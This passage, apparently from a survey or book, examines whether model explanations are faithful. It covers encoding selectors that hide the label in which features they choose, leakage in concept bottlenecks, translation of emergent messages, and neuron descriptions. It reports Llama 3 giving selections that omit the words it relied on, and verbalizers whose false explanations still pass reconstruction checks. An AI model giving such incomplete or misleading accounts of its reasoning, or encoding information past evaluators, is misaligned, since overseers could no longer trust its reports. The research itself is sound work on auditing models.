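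The selector can encode which of ten digits an image shows in the position of a single pixel, even though that pixel's brightness can't distinguish them. If it picks one position for every 3 and another for every 7, the predictor only has to look up the position. This takes ten positions, and the image has 784. Jethani and colleagues prove that whenever the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a selector and predictor penalised for every extra feature will end up selecting at most one.

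To expose the code, they give the selection to an independent reader called EVAL-X:

1. Take a training image and toss a coin for each pixel to decide whether to hide it.
2. Train a new network to name the digit from the pixels that remain, and repeat with new coin tosses for every image.
3. After training, give this network the pixels that the selector chose and measure its accuracy.

The coin tosses don't depend on the digit, so the new network can't learn to infer the digit from which pixels are visible, only from their values. A new reader trained on the selector's own choices would learn the code, just as the original partner did. The machine laypeople in the Explanation Game have this weakness because they learned from the explainers' messages.

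| Method | Accuracy with its own partner | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

INVASE is another existing method. REAL-X is the researchers' own, and BASE-X is a control that shares its training procedure but trains the selector and predictor together. REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor that has learned from random subsets, so its training closely resembles the test used to evaluate it. The low scores may also be slightly too low, because a typical training image has about 392 visible pixels and EVAL-X was never trained to predict from only one or a few. This hardly matters for L2X, since no reader could infer much from the brightness of a single pixel.

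The same thing happened with chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's selections gave 75.0% accuracy with the predictor trained with it, but only 54.0% with EVAL-X, and guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 X-rays, with 1 as the most useful. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. The rankings measure plausibility, and they show that REAL-X picked regions a radiologist would look at.

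### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a formal definition that covers all of these codes. In its introductory example, a selector shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither fact is related to pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis.

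Let $v$ be a set of positions in the input, $x_v$ the values in those positions, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 when the selector chooses exactly $v$. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that have a real chance of occurring,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

The left side is the probability of an answer given the selected values and the fact that the selector chose them. The right side is the probability given the values alone. If the two differ, the selection itself carries information about the answer.

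One of the paper's examples uses three random bits, and one of its experiments uses reviews with the same structure. Each review reads "My day was ADJ1 and the movie was ADJ2", followed by either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Suppose each adjective is equally likely to be positive or negative, the two endings are equally likely, and the label agrees with the adjective describing the movie 90% of the time. The selector receives the whole review and shows only the adjective that describes the movie.

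Suppose the selector shows the first adjective, which is positive. Someone who knows how the selector works can conclude that this adjective describes the film, so the label is positive with probability 0.9. Someone who knows only that the first adjective is positive has to allow for both endings. The adjective describes the film in half of such reviews, where the probability is 0.9, and is irrelevant in the other half, where the probability is 0.5, so the average is 0.7. Because this differs from 0.9, the selection encodes the label. The difference comes from the ending, which the selector used but didn't show.

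The adjective, unlike a comma, is real evidence, but the reader doesn't see the condition that makes it relevant. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. A blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is informative. If the selector shows only the scan, the reader can't see why it was chosen.

This selection would also pass the check that Yu and colleagues added with their third network, because the leftover words, the other adjective and the ending, don't predict the label without the adjective that describes the film. Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR and FRESH, two established tests based on leftovers, give this kind of encoding selection their best possible score.

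EVAL-X does better, but not well enough. Its score here is the average logarithm of the probability that the independent reader gives to the true label. For the single adjective, the reader says 0.7 and is right 90% of the time, so the score is $0.9\ln 0.7 + 0.1\ln 0.3 \approx -0.44$. The same calculation for two other selectors gives:

| What the selector shows | Encodes? | Reader's accuracy | EVAL-X score | STRIPE-X score |
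|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film's adjective and the ending | no | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The film's adjective only | yes | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the first adjective | no | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |

The selection with the best EVAL-X score doesn't encode, and Puli and colleagues prove that this holds in general. But if a length limit allows only one item, the encoding selection scores highest. REAL-X had this problem when it had to pick one of four image patches, making the same choice as an encoding selector on every image in the dataset.

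STRIPE-X, the score they propose instead, subtracts a penalty for encoding. The penalty is the mutual information between the label and whether those inputs were selected, given their values, multiplied by a constant that they set to 20. In the example, the mutual information is about 0.10, so the encoding selection scores far below the others. If the estimates are accurate and the two labels are equally common, a score below −0.69 means that the selection encodes, because a selection that doesn't encode scores at least as well as ignoring the input and giving each label a probability of one half. In practice, additional networks have to estimate the probabilities used in the score, and their errors can falsely indicate encoding or hide it.

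The researchers tried STRIPE-X on Meta's language model Llama 3. They asked it to judge the film in such reviews and to select all the words it had used to do so. For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it", it selected "hollow". When the ending reversed the adjectives, it selected "resplendent". In more than 70% of cases it selected the right adjective but left out the ending. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. Someone reading these selections would conclude that only the adjectives mattered.

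### What an independent reader still misses

An independent reader has learned only what words, commas or pixel positions normally indicate about the answer. It can therefore expose a code made of commas or pixel positions, but it misses one made of words that normally go with the answer. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such a code in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They measured how much more often each word appears in positive film reviews than in negative ones. For each review, they then picked the words most typical of the label a classifier had predicted. The procedure uses only the classifier's prediction, not its inner workings, so the selected words can't reveal how it reached that prediction.

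EVAL-X got 83.7% of the labels right with ten words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than ten percentage points as detection, so these selections escape detection. A single word gave only 61.5% and would be detected. If the selector has direct access to EVAL-X, one word is enough to escape detection, because the selector can search the review for any word that makes EVAL-X output the desired label.

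The proof that the best EVAL-X score goes to a selection that doesn't encode applies to the logarithmic score. Hsia and colleagues used accuracy and a related ranking measure, so their result doesn't contradict it. In the example of the two adjectives, the reader is right 90% of the time whether or not it gets the ending. Only its confidence differs, so measuring accuracy can't reveal the code.

Passing even the stricter test would not show that the model used the selected words. EVAL-X is normally trained on true labels, so it measures whether the words are evidence for the right answer. Puli and colleagues point out that it can be trained on the model's outputs instead, but that would not have exposed the false gloss in the invented hospital. The diagnoses there depended only on the ward, but if a selector always showed whether the patient had a fever, an independent reader could still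 recover 90 of the 100 diagnoses. The selector's choices would not encode the diagnosis, because they would be the same every time.

### Two tests for explanations in free text

Many models write their explanations as sentences instead of selecting words from the input, so masking the input no longer isolates what the explanation contains. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) designed two tests for such models and applied them to versions of the language model T5 that they trained to answer questions and explain the answers. Some versions received the chosen answer as part of their input when writing the explanation, and others did not.

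The counterfactual test inserts a word or short phrase into the input and looks for insertions that change the prediction. If the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted text, the test counts it as unfaithful. In one case, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second was "A tall person in a suit". The model's answer was "neutral", meaning the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the answer to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

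They searched for insertions with random adjectives and adverbs and with a second network trained to propose words. The ranges cover four versions of the model:

| Task | Prediction changed | Insertion missing, among changed cases | Unfaithful, among all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Common-sense questions | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Spotting the absurd sentence | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

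No version was consistently the most faithful. The last column depends on how hard the researchers search for insertions, so it doesn't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. They acknowledge that an insertion can shift the model's focus to another part of the input. For example, "blue" might have made the model treat "tall" differently, and the strange explanation would then be partly accurate. They assume that this is rare and that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway. The test can also pass an unfaithful explanation, because one that copied out the entire input would always contain the inserted word.

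The input reconstruction test checks whether a model's stated reasons are enough to produce the same answer. In one example, the model answered "neutral" and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The researchers turned this explanation into a new pair of sentences, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and the model answered that the first implies the second, so the stated reasons led to a different answer.

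The conversion also removes a possible code for the label. Most explanations for sentence pairs follow templates, and a phrase such as "is the same as" reveals the label regardless of the sentences around it. The test keeps only the two statements, which removes that phrase. Rewording an explanation can also help detect hidden codes, but it may preserve the phrase's meaning.

Atanasova and colleagues could reconstruct inputs for 39–45% of the sentence pairs. They found unfaithful explanations in 8–10% of all pairs, or roughly a fifth of those they could check. (The paper's text gives a figure of up to 14% of all pairs, which doesn't match its table of results.) In the task of spotting the absurd sentence, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, and the answer changed in 23–40% of cases. Some explanations may be faithful despite failing these tests. People leave out what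 the listener can already see when they explain something, and a model trained on human explanations will do the same, so an explanation can be true of the model but too short to serve as an input by itself.

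## Naming learned symbols: a cat-breed classifier and its matched concepts

A symbol that a model has invented has no ordinary meaning, so someone has to explain what it stands for. The words in a selected extract or a written explanation do have ordinary meanings, even when the model uses them for something else. The GE group named each symbol by looking at sample images for it. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Emergent Communication Framework for Explainable AI* (Javar and Wakabayashi, 2025) proposes choosing the name with a statistical test.

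### Five names for a cat classifier

The model classifies a cat in a photograph as a Ragdoll, Persian, Sphynx or Russian Blue. The sender takes features that a ResNet50 image network extracts and outputs a list of symbols, each 1 (on) or 0 (off). The receiver is a linear classifier with a weight for every combination of symbol and breed. For each breed, it adds up the weights of the symbols that are on, then picks the breed with the highest total. Reinforcement learning rewards the sender when the receiver is right and penalises it when the receiver is wrong.

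For the names, a language model suggested 26 visible features, such as "slender body", and people marked each one as present or absent in 400 photographs. The researchers trained on 320 of these, which left about 40 for validation and 40 for the test. The procedure then ran for five cycles:

1. Train the sender and receiver for 30 passes through the training images, and keep the version with the best validation accuracy.
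2. For every pair of a symbol and a human concept, count how often they occur together in the training images, and calculate a p-value with Fisher's exact test. This is the probability of an association at least this strong if the two were unrelated.
3. Match the pair with the lowest p-value, provided it is below 0.1.
4. From then on, replace the matched symbol with the human annotation.

| Cycle | Symbol | Matched concept | p-value | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
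|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z15 | Slender body | 0.0045 | 85% | 75% |
| 2 | Z5 | Slim oval paws | 0.0015 | 95% | 85% |
| 3 | Z17 | No visible whiskers | 0.0065 | 92.5% | 75% |
| 4 | Z24 | Sturdy round paws | 0.0018 | 90% | 80% |
| 5 | Z16 | Long, tapered tail | 0.0080 | 97.5% | 100% |

Javar and Wakabayashi conclude that the model became easier to interpret and more accurate as training went on. Their results come from a single trial.

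### Could chance have produced the matches?

The procedure searched many pairs and reported the best, so a p-value of 0.005 is weaker evidence here than it would be for a pair chosen in advance. The symbols' subscripts reach 24, so there were probably at least 24 symbols, which makes 24 × 26 = 624 pairs. The paper doesn't correct for the size of this search. If no symbol were related to any concept and the tests were independent, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the smallest of 624 would average about 1/625, or 0.0016. One of the five reported values is slightly below that and the other four are above it. The threshold of 0.1 does little to rule out chance matches, since under the same assumptions the probability that all 624 values would exceed it is less than $10^{-28}$.

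This estimate is rough, and its two main flaws both make the matches look worse than they are. Features such as "slender body" and "slim oval paws" tend to occur in the same cats, so the 624 pairs amounted to fewer than 624 independent tests. Fisher's test is also conservative, so its p-values for unrelated yes-or-no data tend to be too large. If the search was equivalent to only 100 independent tests, the smallest p-value expected by chance would be about 0.01, and all five matches would be below it. Even then, a value as low as 0.0015 would occur by chance in about one search out of seven.

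Shuffling the annotations would avoid most of this guesswork. A thousand times over, the researchers could randomly assign each photograph's annotations to another photograph, repeat the whole search, and record the smallest p-value. Shuffling only among cats of the same breed would be stricter, because it would show whether a symbol follows the feature itself or only the breeds that tend to have it.

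Even if the associations are real, they are weak. With 320 images, these p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.15 to 0.18. If a symbol and a concept were each present in half of the images, they would agree in at most 59% of them, compared with 50% by chance. In the invented hospital, symbol 7 had a correlation of 0.79 with fever, and "fever" was still the wrong name for it. A symbol that is rarely on but always occurs with its feature can also have a low correlation, despite being a good match in that sense. The four counts behind each p-value would show whether this is the case, but the paper doesn't report them. It also describes the test only as a test of dependence and doesn't mention checking the direction, so a symbol that tends to be off when a feature is present might get that feature's name.

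The matches are surprisingly weak, given that the sender learned to separate breeds and that body shape and paws differ between breeds. The best pair in the first cycle had a p-value of 0.0045. If a symbol were on for exactly one of four equally common breeds, and a concept were present in exactly that breed, the p-value would be below $10^{-70}$. Most likely, the sender encoded the breed in combinations of symbols, so no single symbol corresponded closely to any of the 26 features.

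The paper shows sample photographs for two of the matched symbols, Z5 and Z17. The paws in the Z5 photographs look fairly consistent. Z17 was named "no visible whiskers", but the photographs that turn it on tend to show one breed, such as Russian Blue, and some of these cats have visible whiskers. Z17 seems to follow the breed, which would make it part of a label code.

### What the replacement does to the name

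Step 4 changes what the name refers to. In the paper's example, the sender outputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 for a cat without long whiskers. The second symbol has been matched with "long whiskers", so the program overwrites it with the human annotation, 0, and the receiver gets 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. "Long whiskers" now accurately describes the receiver's second input because that input is a person's annotation of the cat. The name would be just as accurate if the original symbol had responded to something unrelated to whiskers.

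The 100% accuracy in the last cycle therefore can't show that the symbols had the meanings in the table. By then the receiver was getting human annotations in place of at least four of them. The fifth symbol was matched only after the last cycle's training had finished, so its annotation can't have helped the receiver learn. The other symbols, about 20 or more, still came from the sender and had no names. Two yes-or-no symbols are enough to identify four breeds, so the receiver could have identified the breed from the unnamed symbols alone.

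Replacing the symbol could have been a good test of its name. If Z17 meant "no visible whiskers", swapping it for the annotation while keeping the receiver fixed should hardly change the output. But the procedure trains both networks for another 30 passes after each replacement, which lets them adapt to any difference between the annotation and the symbol. The paper also doesn't report the receiver's weights. In a linear classifier, turning a symbol on adds its weight for each breed to that breed's total, so a table of weights would show how much each named concept mattered.

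Javar and Wakabayashi also compare their model with ordinary concept bottleneck models, which identify the breed only from the human concepts they predict. These averaged 71.5% accuracy with five randomly chosen concepts, 96.5% with ten and 99.5% with 15. The researchers emphasise that their own model reached 100% with only five matched concepts, but it also used the unnamed symbols, which the ordinary models didn't have. It also needs a person to annotate the matched features of every new cat, whereas the ordinary models don't. Its 100% was 40 correct answers out of 40, which a model with a true accuracy of about 93% could also get.

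The researchers acknowledge many of the study's limits. Most symbols remained without a name, and some may have no interpretation at all. They didn't check whether another training run would give the same matches. Their evaluation relies on correlations, which don't show how the model represents a feature, and nothing in training discourages the sender from using spurious correlations. They also didn't tune the ordinary models or try other thresholds for turning a symbol on. They are less cautious in their conclusion, where they treat the stability of the matches as a sign of robustness. The procedure never revises a match once it is found, so the matches couldn't have changed.

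### Leakage

The researchers chose yes-or-no symbols partly because, they write, such symbols prevent information leakage, a known problem in concept bottleneck models. Leakage occurs when the output meant to represent a concept also carries other information and the receiver uses it.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. A second network then had to tell from these two numbers whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the right answer for both concepts was always "no" and the concepts should have been useless for this task. The second network should therefore have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

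The leak came from the probabilities. Suppose the first network assigns a typical 7 a 0.02 probability of being a 4, and a typical 6 a 0.001 probability. Both mean "no", but a receiver that gets the numbers can tell the 7 from the 6. The probability depends on how close the image is to the boundary between 4s and everything else, so it carries information about the image beyond whether it is a 4. The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so leakage can happen even when the two networks aren't trained together.

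Rounding the probabilities to yes or no would have removed the leak in this experiment, but it isn't a general cure. In another, Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and asking which side each image fell on. They then predicted whether a digit was odd or even from these concepts:

| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes or no | Accuracy from probabilities |
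|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Even 100 yes-or-no answers to random, meaningless questions are enough to tell whether a digit is odd or even 78% of the time. The cat model's symbols are also yes-or-no answers, but the sender learned them because they helped to identify the breed.

Whether yes-or-no symbols can leak at all depends on the definition. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the answer $y$ that the soft concepts $\hat c$ (the probabilities) contain beyond the hard ones $c$:

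$$I(y;\hat c\mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the receiver gets only hard symbols, $\hat c$ and $c$ are the same, so the leakage is zero by definition, whatever the symbols respond to. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compares the model's representation of a concept, $\hat C_i$, with the true annotation, $C_i$. Task leakage means that the representation contains more information about the answer than the annotation does, or $I(\hat C_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$. Inter-concept leakage means that the representation contains more information about another concept than the annotation does.

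Z17 can leak under this definition even though it is only ever 0 or 1. A symbol that is on for exactly one of four equally common breeds carries 0.81 bits of information about the breed. The annotation carries none if cats without visible whiskers are equally common in all four breeds.

A bottleneck can also predict its concepts accurately and still leak. To measure this, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. A classifier that gets only the learned versions of the least relevant concepts should do badly. If it does better than one that gets the true annotations, the learned versions must contain extra information about the answer. The paper scores the whole bottleneck by averaging the gap between the two classifiers over longer and longer lists of concepts.

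### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Lists of human concepts are usually incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will fail if its concepts contain only what their names suggest. If they also carry some extra information, the model can be accurate, and people can still improve its answers by correcting its concepts. On this view, such leakage is benign if the model is also trained to answer well when people supply all the concepts.

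An experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows the effect of leaving out a concept. The model had to decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but its two concepts covered only the signs of the first two. When these signs agree, which happens half the time, the answer is certain. Otherwise it depends on the third number, so the best possible accuracy from the two true signs is 75% (the paper gives about 83%, which is too high). The jointly trained model was more than 90% accurate because both concept outputs also carried information about the third number.

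Leakage made the model much better, but a person who read "first number positive, second number negative" still couldn't have known why it said "yes". Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its answers either. That is true of the task, since the two signs can't explain the right answer. But if a model uses only those two signs, they do explain its output. Being able to correct a model is valuable, but it is different from having a faithful explanation.

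The cat model resembles a type of concept bottleneck that adds unlabelled outputs to the named ones to make up for missing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga says information can leak through these extra outputs. Javar and Wakabayashi hope that experts will find new concepts among the unmatched symbols, but when Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model an extra output, it didn't consistently represent the missing concept, which was the sign of the third number. Information about that sign also still leaked into the two named outputs.

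### Translation by belief

Naming single symbols also works poorly when the message is a long list of numbers or when the meaning depends on several symbols together. Another approach is to translate whole messages. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) does this by treating two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs.

The agents in their experiments exchanged lists of 64 real numbers. People had played the same games in English, but nobody had produced pairs of matching messages. One could translate an agent's message into whatever people most often say in the same situation. That favours common phrases over informative ones, so if drivers say "ok" most of the time, nearly everything becomes "ok". Andreas and colleagues instead calculate the belief that each message justifies. Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the speaker is in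 state $s$, given an agent's message and whatever the listener can see, and let $h(s)$ be the same probability given a human message instead. The distance from the agent's message to the human one is

$$D = \sum_{s} b(s)\,\log\frac{b(s)}{h(s)}$$

averaged over the situations in which the messages occur. The translation is the human message with the smallest distance.

Suppose an agent's message means that the target is the red square with probability 0.9 and the blue one with probability 0.1. The probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 when people say "red", and 0.5 each when people say "dark". The distance from the message to "red" is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2) \approx 0.04$ and the distance to "dark" is about 0.37, so the translation is "red".

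Andreas and colleagues considered defining meaning by what the listener does, but rejected that definition for the purpose of understanding messages. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The listener must pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. The hexagon and the only shape with few sides are large, and the other many-sided shape is small. To make the listener pull the right lever for the hexagon, a translator would have to translate "hexagon" as "few". The listener would then act correctly while falsely believing that the shape has few sides.

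Translating by action captures a message's effect on the output, while translating by belief captures what can be inferred from the message about the input. In the invented hospital, symbol 7 justifies the same beliefs about a patient as "ward B", so translating by belief would give "ward B" rather than "fever". If the only available phrases were "fever" and "no fever", it would have to give one of them. Like any method that never intervenes, it also can't separate features that always occur together.

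The method did well on games in which the agents had to identify a colour or a bird. In a harder game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to avoid a collision. A simulated human listener read a translated message and had to choose which of two states the sending car had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations. Another agent that got the original message was right 85% of the time. So most of what the message conveyed was missing from the English, or the listener couldn't use it. The simulated listener agreed with real people on 77% of these judgements.

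### Translation without a dictionary

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* translates agents' messages without the records of people playing the same game that Andreas and colleagues needed. The agents sent six-symbol messages, from a vocabulary of 64, to identify one photograph among ten. The researchers took a translation system that had already learned English and trained it further on the agents' messages and human captions of photographs, without pairing messages with captions. Such a system learns to map both languages into a shared space, partly by translating sentences into the other language and back.

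BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human caption, on a scale up to 100. Translations of messages from the best type of game scored 9.2, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. The same method scored 5.7 when translating Chinese captions. CLIP measures how well a text fits a picture. The best translations scored 0.19, human captions 0.29, and translations of the untrained agents' messages 0.15, so the best translations covered less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents' messages and human captions.

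*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* reports that the translations usually capture the main subject but sometimes add things that aren't in the picture. One ends with "and a mouse", although the photograph shows no mouse. The researchers suspect that the translator pads its sentences to the length of the captions it learned from. These additions come from the translator, and the agents may have used their symbols well. But someone who sees only the English can't tell which words came from the message and which came from the translator's knowledge of captions.

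Some of the BLEU score may also come from that knowledge. The researchers suspect that the agents relied on camera angle, background and size when all ten photographs showed the same kind of object, such as giraffes. Yet translations of these messages scored 7.4, compared with 6.1 when the agents had to tell giraffes from cows and other animals. A message may still indicate that the picture shows a giraffe, but a good score doesn't mean the receiver used that fact. Comparing each translation with the captions of a different photograph would show how much of the score comes from stock phrases.

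Agents trained from different random starting points also developed different languages, and a picture whose message translated well in one language was no more likely to translate well in another. Anyone glossing the messages therefore has to start over after each retraining. For future work, the researchers propose translating messages into English and back, then giving the result to the original receiver. If the receiver still picked the right photograph, the English would have preserved the information it needed.

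A more basic obstacle is that short messages with little variety offer few patterns to match. If a language had only two messages, both equally common, no amount of text could show which meant "cat" and which meant "dog". In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) prove for two simplified models of language that translation errors decrease as the language becomes more complex and shares more common ground with the target. This suggests that the messages of a medical classifier that sends one of five symbols would be hard to translate.

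### Rules instead of translations

The claim made for ASRD (Automated Semantic Rules Detection) is smaller. The method looks for parts of a message that stay the same whenever the input has a certain property. It first groups the inputs by that property, for example by putting together all pictures that contain two circles. In each group it finds the positions where every message has the same symbol, then discards those where the symbol is the same in all groups. The result is a rule that links the remaining pattern to the property.

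*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* applied it to pictures of two simple shapes, one to the right of, above, or diagonal to the other. Each message had ten symbols, but in one set of agents seven never changed. The other three followed rules such as "if both shapes are filled but different, all three are 10". No rule concerned the position of the shapes, and the researchers conclude that the messages didn't convey it.

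That negative result is useful because a person reading the messages would probably have expected one symbol to stand for the position. It is also plausible, since the receivers identified the right picture only 23.5% of the time. But ASRD can miss information that depends on context. If the agents used 8 for "above" when the first shape was a square and 9 when it was a circle, no symbol would stay the same in all messages about shapes above one another. The researchers also excluded messages that made up less than 15% of those for a given combination of shapes and position. This makes the rules tidier, but it can remove exceptions that are the best evidence against a gloss, as the feverish patients outside ward B were in the hospital example.

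The agents succeeded about 95% of the time on real photographs of people, animals and round objects, but their messages were almost unrelated to the photographs' labelled attributes. ASRD found rules in which a whole string of symbols stood for one value, such as "skateboarding", and the individual symbols had no meaning of their own. The researchers say that ASRD may not work well on such languages. ASRD also examines only the sender's messages, so it can't show whether the receiver uses the patterns it finds.

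### Two tests for a name

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements for naming a single neuron in a language model, and they suit learned symbols equally well. First, the neuron should be active on all the inputs that the name describes, and only on those. Second, the neuron should carry the concept causally, so that changing its value changes the model's output in the way the name implies.

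The first test would measure how many of the cats without visible whiskers turn Z17 on, and how many of the cats that turn it on have no visible whiskers. Fisher's test checks only whether these numbers differ from chance. The second test would turn Z17 on or off and check whether the predicted breed changes as it should for a cat with or without whiskers. This test would need the original symbol, because replacing the symbol with its annotation would make it a test of the annotation.

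Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and to score how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. Huang and colleagues applied both tests to 300 descriptions from the best-scoring 0.6%. The neurons were active on only 64% of the inputs that their descriptions covered, and only half of the inputs that activated them fitted the descriptions. A neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

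Among these 300 neurons, GPT-4's own scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the results of the stricter test, so they did not indicate which descriptions would do poorly on it. Each score was based on ten text excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Ten excerpts chosen this way will almost never include "2001", so the description gets a perfect score although it is wrong about half of what it covers. The GE group's sample images and the photographs for Z17 have the same weakness, because they were chosen by starting from the symbol, without a search for cases in which the name applies but the symbol is off.

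For the causal test, Huang and colleagues used tasks that the model always got right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They then gave a neuron the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001". They tested groups of neurons with similar descriptions on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though those for numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the concept had far more effect. The model therefore did use some neurons for these concepts, but choosing neurons by their descriptions mostly missed them.

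The neurons themselves may be part of the problem. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. In the first layer, producing 80% of the effect took the 20% of neurons that correlated best with the concept, which is hundreds of neurons. If a model spreads a concept over that many neurons, no description of a single neuron can pass the causal test. The cat model may have similarly spread the breed over its symbols.

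Some names are too vague to be shown wrong. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether a name like "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Other names, such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", make no clear prediction about 1995. They suggest that a programming language might be better for such explanations, since whoever writes the name would have to decide exactly what it covers.

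## Natural language autoencoders: describing a model's activations in English

In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published a method that describes a whole activation instead of naming single neurons. An activation here is the list of thousands of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to turn that list into a few lines of English and a second to turn the English back into the list. The two networks learned together as sender and receiver, with the English as their message.

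Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. The technical paper claims less. Two outside researchers have since audited a version released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model reads some text, and its weights stay fixed. Researchers take its activation $h$ for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
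2. The verbalizer gets a prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with $h$ inserted where a word would normally go. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that $h$ came from, reads $z$ and outputs an estimate $R(z)$ of the activation.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

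Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs this average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the activations and their estimates, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. The formula compares only vectors, so this score doesn't mean that 70% of the text is true.

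The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer outputs discrete words, so it learns from rewards, as the signalling agents did with REINFORCE. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more probable.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize text snippets, and first trained both networks on pairs of activations and summaries. This supervised training gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the reward training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

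The loss doesn't require $z$ to be readable or related to what $h$ encodes. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The supervised start keeps the text in English, along with a penalty for drifting away from the style it taught. That style comes from the prompt for the summaries, in which the researchers asked Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of the snippet. They say the prompt is deliberately leading. When an explanation reads like a thought, this is partly because the training examples were written that way.

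A readable explanation can also be false and still allow the reconstructor to recover the activation accurately. Suppose an activation encodes "ward B" and the verbalizer always writes "fever" for it. The reconstructor learns to turn "fever" into the vector for ward B, so the reconstruction error falls to zero even though every explanation is wrong.

Explanations don't always improve as reconstruction does. On Anthropic's five tests of whether explanations contain known facts about the input, scores rose during training on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, such as from 83% to 86%. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained new pairs for the open model Qwen3-8B. (This isn't an independent replication, since Mossing also worked on the original method.) They had Qwen answer maths problems without written working and checked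 whether the explanation named a plausible technique. The score rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, while reconstruction kept improving. The same happened when they tried to infer from the explanations when a book was written.

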